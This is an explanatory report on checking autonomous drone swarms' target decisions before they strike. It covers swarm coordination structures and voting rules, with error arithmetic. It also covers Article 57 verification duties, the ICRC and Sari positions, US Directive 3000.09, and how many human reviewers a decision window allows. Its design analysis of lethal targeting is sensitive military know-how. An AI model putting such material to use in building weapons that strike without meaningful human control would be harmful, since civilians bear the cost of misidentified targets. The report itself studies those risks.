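# Verifying the Decisions of Autonomous Weapon Swarms Before They Fire

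## What a swarm's group decision is and how it is made

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another towards a common goal. Armed forces are now combining the two. Software on a group of armed drones can pick out many targets at once, divide them among the aircraft and time the strikes, faster than a person could look at each target. The swarm's group decision is its choice of what to attack, which machine attacks each target, and when. Anyone checking that decision before the weapons fire needs to know what it consists of and where in the system it first exists in a form that a person could read.

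In an invented example, a commander launches 200 drones over a contested district, and their software proposes 80 targets. Two minutes pass between proposal and strike, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one target. Each proposal is a nomination, which is a machine's proposal to attack a particular person or object. Target verification means establishing, before an attack, that the force may lawfully attack that particular target. The decision window is the time between a nomination and the last moment a person can stop the attack. Here it is at most two minutes, and less if the drones cannot turn away in their final seconds.

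When engineers say that a swarm "decides" or "votes", they mean that software on several aircraft exchanges data and computes an output that determines how the aircraft fly.

### Many drones are not yet a swarm

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes swarms from other groups of weapons by their internal coordination. An operator steers a swarm, or part of one, as a unit. Verbruggen suggests the word "proto-swarm" for attacks in which many weapons arrive together without any internal coordination. Artem Veselov makes the same distinction in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). A hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, but they would come much closer to a swarm if they exchanged information and redistributed targets after losses. Groups that follow one synchronised plan without communicating fall in between. All of these can look alike from the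 ground. By this test, the Russian raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are salvos, since no public evidence shows that Shaheds divide targets among themselves.

Operation Spider's Web is the clearest example of a very large drone attack that apparently involved no group decision. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 small drones, by Militarnyi's count, after smuggling them close to their targets. Individual pilots reportedly flew them, one per drone, according to Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy. If so, a checker would have faced 117 separate decisions, each with a pilot already looking at the target.

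### Four ways to coordinate, and where a person could look

Verbruggen sorts swarms into four structures, two with a central planner and two without.

Under central control, one leader, which can be a computer on the ground, commands every machine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a working system that carries cargo instead of weapons. An operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that keep the aircraft from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. A central plan is the easiest kind to check because it exists complete, in one place, before any command goes out. A designer can therefore make the system display the plan and wait for approval. Central planning has military drawbacks, however, because it takes heavy computation and distributes commands slowly, and the group suffers badly if it loses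 its leader.

Hierarchical coordination passes tasks down through layers. A lead aircraft might give ten targets to each of several sub-leaders, whose software then pairs targets with drones. The Russian firm Kronshtadt has promoted something close to this, a large uncrewed combat aircraft called Grom that would manage up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no public evidence that anyone has fielded it. A person can inspect the top-level allocation before it goes down the chain. But software at a lower level, perhaps on board a sub-leader, pairs each drone with its target, and a person sees that pairing in time only if the sub-leader sends it back up and waits. Reports that pass through leaders arrive late, a delay Verbruggen associates particularly with hierarchies.

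Coordination by consensus has no leader. In a vote, each drone broadcasts its own reading of an object, and the group acts once enough readings match. In an auction, the software on each drone calculates what attacking a given target would require of that drone, such as distance or battery charge, and broadcasts the figure as a bid. The drone with the lowest bid takes the target, and bidding continues until every target has a drone. The one good time for a person to review the decision is after the vote or auction closes and before the drones act on the result. This is possible only if the designer builds in a pause and the radio link can carry the result to the operator and the answer back. Reviewing earlier helps little, because people cannot readily perceive a consensus while it is forming.

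In emergent coordination, each drone responds only to the drones around it, as birds do in a flock. These interactions produce emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any single drone. Russia's V2U attack drone may work partly in this way. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, the colour of a V2U's wings sets its place in the order of attack. For example, a red drone takes the highest-priority target and an orange one takes the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over the red one's target. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may move ahead in the order and take its followers with it. Bondar, however, treats the role of the wing markings as an unconfirmed inference from imagery.

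A purely emergent swarm has no complete plan before it attacks. A person can study its rules before launch but can watch the outcome only as it takes effect. Verbruggen cites some researchers who think an operator might struggle even to abort such a swarm once it acts dangerously.

The decentralised kinds give a checker the least to examine, but armed forces have good reasons to want them. These kinds need less bandwidth and have no single leader for an enemy to jam or shoot down.

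### What is in a group decision

The group decision about the 80 nominations has five parts, and any one of them can be wrong while the rest are right.

The candidate list contains the 80 entries, two of which may be the same lorry filmed from two sides. Identification is the claim attached to each entry, for instance that number 37 carries ammunition rather than groceries. Assignment pairs drones with targets, and so determines which warhead arrives, from which direction, and therefore what else is in danger. Timing fixes the order and moment of the strikes. This matters because a correct identification can become outdated during the flight if a bus pulls up beside the lorry. The conditions for calling off a strike determine what makes a drone break away and what it does if it loses its radio link.

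Systems differ in how much of this they leave to a person. With Pasika, a control system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, drones fly to an area and orbit there until a person instructs them to strike targets that the operator has identified. Alex Fink, who heads the Ukrainian-American software company Swarmer, told the news agency AFP that either pilots take over and attack by hand, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes autonomously (Kyiv Post, *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*). In a Chinese demonstration, shown in footage released with state broadcaster CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), software itself picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets.

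*The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute FFI, gives a common description of the division of labour, in which the operator decides what should happen and the software determines how. Nemyx, the swarming software of the American company Auterion, automatically gives a lost drone's target to another drone. If an operator approves drone 12 for target 37 and drone 12 is lost, drone 140 may be sent instead, from another side and perhaps with a different warhead. It is unclear whether that substitution changes only how the operator's decision is carried out or also what the operator decided.

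The ability to call off an attack deserves the same suspicion. Engineers at the Chinese electronics group CETC claim that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). If so, losing contact with the operator would not by itself stop those drones, and whoever approves such a system should know that beforehand.

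### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control people have over an attack. "In the loop" means a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" means a person supervises and can veto, and "out of the loop" means no person can intervene.

The phrases describe parts of a decision better than they describe whole weapons. With Russia's cheap Molniya drone, for example, an operator designates a target and locks on to it, and computer vision then corrects the flight path. If the link breaks, the drone continues its attack without further input. So a person is in the loop for the choice of target, but possibly not for the last stretch of the flight. The V2U has moved further from human control. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no external communication system. Once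 a drone without such a system is in the air, human control consists of whatever limits were set before launch on target type, area, duration and number of attacks.

Having an operator in the loop does not by itself ensure substantive control, meaning a human step that can change the outcome for good reasons. An operator who taps "approve" 80 times in two minutes is in the loop by definition, but that control may be nominal, existing only on paper. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes such approvals easy to give.

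### How five readings become one action

When several drones observe the same object, a composition rule combines their readings or votes into one group decision about how to act. Engineers and commanders choose this rule long before the swarm flies, as Oktenli stresses in the Lieber Institute article. If the design never required a human decision, a commander cannot find one afterwards.

Oktenli describes three patterns in how drone groups operate in Ukraine. In the first, a small group engages only when every member's targeting threshold is met. In the second, the operation succeeds when enough members reach their targets, so the lawfulness of the whole attack can't be judged from any single drone's conduct. In the third, one lead element coordinates and the others follow.

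Arithmetic shows how much the rule matters. Suppose five drones observe a civilian lorry, and the software on each has a 5% chance of labelling it a military vehicle. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one drone does not change the chance of a mistake by another.

- If any one drone's label is enough for an attack, the group errs unless all five are right: 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23% of the time.
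- If the attack needs a majority, at least three drones must err together: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%. (The 10 and the 5 count the ways of picking three or four drones out of five.)
- If the attack needs unanimity, all five must err: 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

The apparent safety of a unanimous vote depends almost entirely on the assumption that the drones err independently, which suits swarms badly. Designers generally picture a swarm as many copies of one simple machine, and copies tend to fail alike. A shared error is a mistake that many machines make together because they use the same software, data or deceived sensors. If the tarpaulin on that lorry fools one drone's image recognition, it may well fool all five. In the extreme case, where every error is shared, five votes carry no more information than one, and every voting rule errs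 5% of the time.

Real swarms will probably fall between the extremes, and such swarms perform closer to the worse one than one might guess. Suppose one lorry in a hundred fools all five drones at once, their other errors are independent, and each drone is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

| Rule for attacking | All errors independent | One lorry in 100 fools all five | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
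| Any one drone | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| Majority | 0.12% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Unanimity | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 5% |

With that small shared component, the drones are all wrong together about 32,000 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adding more identical drones does not help, because the shared component alone makes them all wrong 1% of the time. A developer's report that "all the drones agreed" is therefore little evidence that the decision was right until someone measures how often their mistakes coincide.

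Strict rules also make a swarm miss genuine targets. If each drone recognises a genuine military vehicle 95% of the time, again independently, a unanimity rule lets about 23% of them go. The any-one rule misses almost none, which gives a commander under attack an obvious reason to prefer it.

In a swarm that follows a leader, the drones share the leader's errors, so an enemy who misleads the leader misleads every follower. Oktenli describes a slower attack, in which an adversary feeds a swarm a gradually distorted picture over weeks. The drones' records would remain consistent with one another, and the recorded probabilities would look orderly. Comparing the drones with one another cannot expose this kind of error, so a check has to use information from outside the swarm.

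### What armed forces have fielded by late 2026

Operational military swarms came much sooner than the few decades Verbruggen predicted in 2019. According to The Straits Times, Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down groups firing rockets, though it is unclear how the drones communicated. Ukraine and Russia have since used small groups of drones in combat.

The best-documented cases are Ukrainian. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how one officer's unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight drones at once. Tests had involved up to 25, and the company was preparing one with 100. In one swarm of three, a single operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then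 attacked it automatically. Pasika is also used in combat, and an operator in Ukraine's National Guard credits it with stopping massed assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to halt.

Officials sound more reserved. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP in May 2026 that swarms were "currently in the testing phase", while Fink dated Swarmer's first combat use to April 2024. Both can be right if a few units fly swarms of three or eight drones and none routinely flies dozens. Militarnyi was still citing swarms of three, eight and 25 in August 2026, which suggests either that sizes had barely grown or that units had stopped publishing them. Swarmer also advertises more than 100,000 combat missions, but its technology does more than coordinate swarms, so the figure can't be read as a count of swarm attacks. The number of drones in a strike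 doesn't show whether they flew as a swarm either. When Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones in March 2026, The Straits Times said only that swarms may have played a role.

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) puts the size of V2U groups at two to around half a dozen, and Bondar describes formations of six or seven. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them formed a circle before diving on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, apparently at civilian vehicles and people near a market. The V2U's use in combat is well established, but the evidence that V2Us coordinate with each other is thinner. Much of it comes from Beskrestnov, and Ukraine's military intelligence did not address swarming when it published its findings on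 the drone. More recent news concerns drones acting singly. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but neither fact shows that those drones make choices as a group.

The largest numbers come from Chinese demonstrations. CCTV says that one vehicle of CETC's Atlas system carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds, and that a single operator can control up to 96. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds the claim somewhat credible given Chinese civilian work on swarming. But CCTV is a state broadcaster describing a test range where the organisers had set out the targets, and one successful strike is not enough to estimate an error rate. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026) describes another state television report,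 from January, on a defence university test in which one soldier controlled a swarm.

American tests have been far smaller. In a live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator commanded three drones against three separate targets, according to Janes (2026), which relied on Auterion's account. Auterion's swarming software is to be available on thousands of drones planned for Ukraine. Norway's army has received its first swarm drones. Washington's larger step so far is organisational. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. The command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027, and an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. The founding memorandum, as summarised by the military analyst Mick Ryan (2026), gives the command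 its own personnel, budget and buying authority and assigns it to support the existing regional commands.

Some Ukrainian analysts estimated in spring 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale. The illustration's swarm of 200 drones is 25 times larger than the group of eight that Ukrainian units had reportedly flown in combat, and about twice the number that CETC claims one operator can control.

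## What has to be verified, by whom and by when

The people who send a swarm to attack have a legal duty to check its targets, whatever the size of the swarm. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states, places this duty on anyone who plans an attack or takes the decision to launch one. They must "do everything feasible" to make sure that the targets are military objectives, are neither civilian nor specially protected, and may be attacked under the rest of the Protocol. Customary international law contains the same rule, so the duty also binds countries that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

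An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a lorry that soldiers have requisitioned qualifies only by its use and stops qualifying when they hand it back. People are harder to classify because a soldier who surrenders or loses consciousness gains protection within seconds.

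Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, stresses in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the duty to verify concerns the particular thing about to be hit. A commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still establish whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds the same approach in the case law. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. They looked at who had been targeted in each incident. A commander therefore cannot verify 80 nominations by showing that the district is full of enemy vehicles.

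The Protocol's drafters disagreed about who owes the duty. Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry it out, but most states now interpret it more broadly. Sari recounts that, under the British military manual, anyone with some discretion over how to attack can be responsible, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. In the invented example, that covers the commander who chose the district and the target classes, and probably also an operator with a veto. It is less clear whether it covers an engineer who set the recognition threshold months earlier.

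The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack begins, because an entry on a target list can become outdated within hours. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit inside it has moved elsewhere.

### How much checking is feasible

Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Verification is therefore an obligation of conduct, which means that attackers must make a proper effort, but an honest mistake after that effort does not breach the rule. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. The British delegation called an absolute duty unrealistic, and the conference adopted a feasibility standard instead.

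Military considerations can include the danger to troops who would have to gather more information, or competing demands on a few reconnaissance aircraft. Views also differ on how sure an attacker must be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, took the strictest view in its 1987 commentary, calling for more information even when doubt is slight. In Sari's survey of national manuals, Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a belief held in good faith and rules out speculation.

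These phrases are hard to build into a swarm's recognition software, which needs a numerical threshold. A force that turned Norway's standard into a software setting could attack at 51% confidence. On average, about 39 of 80 such nominations would be wrong, an error rate no responsible commander would accept. Sari thinks a single fixed threshold is a mistake, since the certainty required should depend on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a misidentification would cause.

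The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse omitting a precaution that another weapon or method would have made feasible. If a slower weapon would let someone intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to choose it. If feasibility depended only on conditions after launch, such as the two-minute decision window, a force could shrink its legal duty by buying faster weapons.

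Sari partly agrees. If people can verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, he thinks the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. But he would allow a force to leave them out if it would lose the military advantage by waiting, provided that the machine can verify to the required standard and the likely humanitarian harm does not outweigh the benefit. That exception might cover a rocket launcher that fires and drives away within three minutes. It is much harder to apply to an ammunition lorry that will still be there in an hour. If the swarm's designers gave both targets the same two minutes, they chose to rush the decision about the lorry.

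### Why proportionality has to wait for a target

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Nobody can make that comparison without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it.

Number 37 on the swarm's list is the lorry that may be carrying ammunition. If it is, destroying it has military value, but the load may explode and damage the flats next to it. If it is carrying groceries to civilians, destroying it has no military value and is unlawful however little damage it does. The target therefore has to be verified before military advantage can be weighed against civilian harm. Sari goes further and argues that the proportionality rule applies only to an attack on a specific military objective, so it does not apply until a person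 or a machine has chosen one.

A swarm also raises the question of whether 80 strikes call for one proportionality judgement or 80. Several states weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a real connection, such as those on several radars in one air-defence system. On that reading, an attacker using one swarm against 80 unrelated vehicles has to assess the advantage of each strike separately. But the expected harm can accumulate across strikes. Three warheads around the same block of flats may together cause damage that none of them would cause alone, and someone looking at one nomination at a time could miss it.

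### The four elements of verification

Article 57 contains no list of steps. Sari derives four from its wording, its drafting history and military practice.

An attacker must first gather information about the object and the wider situation, then assess how reliable that information is, since early observations may be wrong or out of date and the enemy may be deceiving the sensors. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Matching votes from drones with identical cameras and software would not meet that preference.

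The third element, legal characterisation, applies the legal definitions to the facts to decide whether the object is a military objective and whether any rule protects it. In the last, which Sari calls individuation, someone or something has to confirm that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the first three. The right object and the wrong one can be very close together. In the Iranian city of Minab, an elementary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and a strike on the school killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. US officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in the campaign, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes, but that does not establish that AI nominated the school.

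In a planned NATO attack, staff spread the four elements over days or weeks. Analysts find a candidate and build a file on it, and a quality check tests the intelligence in the file. Validation then determines whether the target is lawful, and a commander approves it. All of this work concerns a description of a target, so immediately before firing, the crew must still make a positive identification, meaning they establish with reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is the validated target. In Sari's analysis, the duty is complete only then. When a target appears unexpectedly, a single team may take the same steps in quick succession, tracking the object throughout so that the identification stays valid.

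A strike in Ukraine shows how one element can fail while another succeeds. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, describes how people directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target, apparently propane tanks. If so, the software may have selected the kind of object it was meant to find. The more serious problem would then be the legal characterisation of the station that people had chosen, because a petrol station is a civilian object unless its location, purpose or use makes it a military objective.

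### Two weapons that divide the work differently

How much a machine must verify depends on which tasks its operators leave to it. Sari compares two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons.

The Harpy is a loitering munition that flies to a set area and circles there, searching for radar emissions. Its software compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and the weapon dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack. People complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that this class of radar is a military objective, assembling the library and setting how close a match must be. The Harpy then gathers the signals, assesses the match and singles out the emitter. The weapon does little of the characterisation itself because it recognises targets by the same feature that defines the class. It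 also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track the target for long.

The second is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image-recognition software. In normal use, a pilot selects the type of target and assigns each weapon a particular target. Sari imagines a freer use, which is close to what a swarm does. The system would search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows, rank the objects it finds, distribute the attack among them and track each one until impact.

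The machine does more of the verification here for three reasons. First, the software recognises vehicles by their appearance, which is only a proxy for the legally relevant facts. Second, a vehicle can move between detection and impact, so correct identification also depends on accurate tracking. Third, the manufacturer describes the software as learning what its targets look like. If the software could change its own target profile or confidence threshold after launch, it would be partly making a new legal characterisation rather than just applying the one people had made.

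Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty when activating either kind of weapon. People can fully describe the class of target at that point, but there is not yet a particular object to single out. For the same reason, they cannot yet settle whether an attack would be proportionate, or meet the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least.

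He sees three ways to deal with what remains. The weapon can send its information to a person and wait for an answer, which takes time. The force can leave the judgement to the machine, though nearly everyone agrees that today's AI cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Or engineers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This last option requires the least advanced technology but makes the weapon much less useful, especially in towns, where almost any strike will damage something civilian.

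### The Red Cross position

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and may not delegate this to a machine. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but they may not decide whether an object is a military objective.

People take no part in selecting targets after activation, so any human assessment has to come earlier. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. Before launch, the user must establish that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is possible only if the force tightly limits how and where it uses the weapon.

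The ICRC also points to the continuing obligation to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and concludes that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution. It wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time.

Sari objects that if only people may make legal determinations, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, because nobody can classify an object that nobody has yet found. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC wants to ban certain autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, because software that matches a sensor reading to a target profile at a set level of confidence is already doing part of what Article 57 requires. He argues that the article makes planners and decision-makers responsible for verification but does not specify that they must carry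 out every step themselves.

The Protocol's rule on doubt is a harder case for Sari. It requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person or object is civilian, and doubt sounds like something only a person can have. The lawyer Damian Copeland argues that a state may therefore require people to perform or directly control the functions such rules govern. Sari replies that software can apply the presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable threshold.

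His main objection is weaker when the setting leaves little to judge. Suppose people have established that every emitter with a certain signature in one stretch of desert is a hostile radar. The Harpy's match then settles a factual question whose legal consequence people have already worked out. It makes little difference whether the match is called a technical task, as the ICRC can call it, or part of verification, as Sari can.

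The disagreement matters for objects like the lorry, which may look the same whether it is carrying shells or bread. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from such targets altogether, while Sari would ask whether the machine can meet the standard the law sets for people, though he does not show that any existing system can.

### Both readings applied to a swarm

Suppose the commander sends the 200 drones to find self-propelled howitzers in the contested district. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must be satisfied before launch that anything that could trigger a strike will be a howitzer worth destroying, and that striking it there will not cause excessive civilian harm. That would be very hard to establish in a district where people still live.

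Sari's reading removes the need to settle every case in advance. But once the swarm has made its 80 nominations, the operators or the software must single out 80 objects and judge proportionality for each within two minutes. If neither can do that, the drones have to break off. Both readings make the launch hard to justify, but Sari's at least lets the swarm attack any howitzers it finds in empty fields.

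Swarms also create a problem that a single Harpy does not, because one drone may have to take over a target from another. When drone 140 replaces drone 12, its software has to find the same vehicle from a different angle, perhaps in a street with several similar ones. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. The same precaution makes sense for a vehicle whenever one drone takes over from another.

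The composition rule is also part of assessing reliability, so whoever sets it helps set the legal standard of certainty. An officer who switches from a majority vote to the any-one rule to catch more targets accepts a higher risk of mistaken attacks, and is making a decision about verification whether or not a lawyer is involved.

The ICRC is most concerned about emergent behaviour. It doubts that a commander could anticipate a swarm's effects well enough to direct or limit them if the swarm's conduct can be predicted only as a set of probabilities. It concludes that machine-learning systems of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere. This objection applies less to a swarm that follows a complete plan that a person can see before the attack. The ICRC is also concerned that using large numbers of drones to attack people may violate the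 ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, if the drones cannot recognise surrender or injury.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last known to have changed in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Hegseth (2026), the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons function as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow for termination. The Pentagon also requires extensive testing and senior review before it approves a system (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

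The Directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It sets conditions for developing and fielding autonomous weapon systems, and requiring that approval would prohibit the weapons it regulates. People can exercise the required judgement earlier, when they choose the target class, the area and the moment of launch. How much judgement is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

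Under the Directive's definitions, a swarm might not count as an autonomous weapon even if nobody has looked at a single target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator who approves all 80 nominations with one tap has arguably selected a specific group. Some delegations at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have raised a similar worry about people who approve a machine's proposals without examining them.

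On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline fell in early September and a revised version may already be in force, so anyone seeking approval for a swarm should check which text applies. Gallego feared that a hurried revision could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

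American targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV reports that a revision, which the military approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg reviewed, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the department can change without violating the 2023 Directive.

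For the invented swarm, people and machines could divide the four elements as follows.

| Element | Before launch | For each target | For the group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People and machines study the district and the civilian objects in it that resemble targets. | The drones' sensors do most of it. A person can add to it if the radio link carries images. | Software merges the reports and removes duplicates. People can add information from outside the swarm. |
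| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence threshold and the composition rule, and measure how often the drones' errors coincide. | Software compares the match with the threshold. A person can look for signs that the target profile leaves out. | Software can count how many drones agree, but exposing a shared error takes outside information. |
| Legal characterisation | People decide which classes of object are military objectives in this area and period. | Software can apply the class to objects such as howitzers. For a lorry that may carry ammunition, a person should decide, and lawyers dispute whether a machine ever may. | Neither can settle it for the group as a whole, because each of the 80 objects needs its own answer. |
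| Singling out the actual target | Neither can do it, unless people have already found and chosen the particular objects. | Software can do it by tracking the object until impact. A person needs a live image and time to respond. | Software must keep each target number attached to the same object when drones swap. A person can check the final list if the swarm pauses. |

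## How much time a person has for each decision

One person can't properly check 80 nominations in two minutes, but a large enough team might. The team size needed depends on the number of nominations, how long a proper check takes, and how much of the decision window reviewers can use.

Reviewers needed = nominations × seconds per check ÷ usable seconds in the decision window

In the invented example, each check takes 30 seconds, so 80 checks would take one person 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. The window is 120 seconds. If sending pictures to the reviewers and answers back to the drones takes 15 seconds, 105 remain for the checks. Dividing 2,400 by 105 gives 22.9, so the force needs at least 23 reviewers. A single reviewer covering the whole list would have about 1.3 seconds per target.

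Even 23 reviewers are slightly too few. In 105 seconds, each can finish three checks and get halfway through a fourth. Together they complete 69 checks and leave 11 targets not fully checked, unless two people can split a check. If they can't, the force needs 27 reviewers. All 27 must be at their screens with nothing else to do when the nominations arrive, and the calculation assumes that nobody hesitates or spends longer on a doubtful lorry than on a howitzer in an open field.

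### Where people can still check every target

The table varies one quantity at a time and keeps the 15 seconds of communication throughout.

| Case | Nominations | Time per check | Decision window | Reviewers by the formula | Reviewers if nobody splits a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 80 | 30 s | 2 min | 23 | 27 |
| Three targets | 3 | 30 s | 2 min | 1 | 1 |
| Eight targets | 8 | 30 s | 2 min | 3 | 3 |
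| A swarm five times larger | 400 | 30 s | 2 min | 115 | 134 |
| A quicker check | 80 | 10 s | 2 min | 8 | 8 |
| A more thorough check | 80 | 2 min | 2 min | 92 | No number is enough |
| A longer window | 80 | 30 s | 10 min | 5 | 5 |
| A much longer window | 80 | 30 s | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |

One to three reviewers can still keep up with a swarm of three to eight drones, the size that Ukrainian units have reportedly flown in combat. Giving reviewers more time also helps a great deal, and designers partly control how much they get. Drones can circle while they wait for an answer, as Pasika's do, but this uses up battery charge and gives the enemy longer to shoot at them.

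A ten-second check may not establish what a 30-second one does, but a force may be tempted to shorten the check because doing so costs nothing and cuts the team from 27 to eight. If the force can count a glance as a check, it can make any swarm look manageable.

The formula fails when one check takes longer than the usable window, because nobody can finish even one, and hiring 92 people doesn't help. The thorough check could take that long, since finding out what a lorry is carrying might mean watching it for several minutes or calling another unit. Air defence can run into the same limit. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That argument is reasonable for interceptors, because an attack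 drone in flight is usually easier to classify than a lorry in a street, but it doesn't apply to a swarm hunting vehicles in a town.

### Why fan-out gives a more hopeful number

An older formula from robotics research gives much more optimistic estimates of how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich call this number fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

Fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

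Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it performing acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. While it drives, its user can deal with other robots. If a drone flies acceptably for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, its operator can handle 1 + 600 ÷ 30 = 21 drones. Ten operators could run all 200 drones in the example.

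Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic because machines also have to wait when two need help at once or when the operator doesn't notice that one is in trouble. They add the waiting time to the interaction time, so an average wait of 30 seconds cuts the fan-out in this example from 21 to 11. In their simulation of one operator supervising four aircraft attacking air defences, allowing for waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. They treat even the corrected number as an upper limit.

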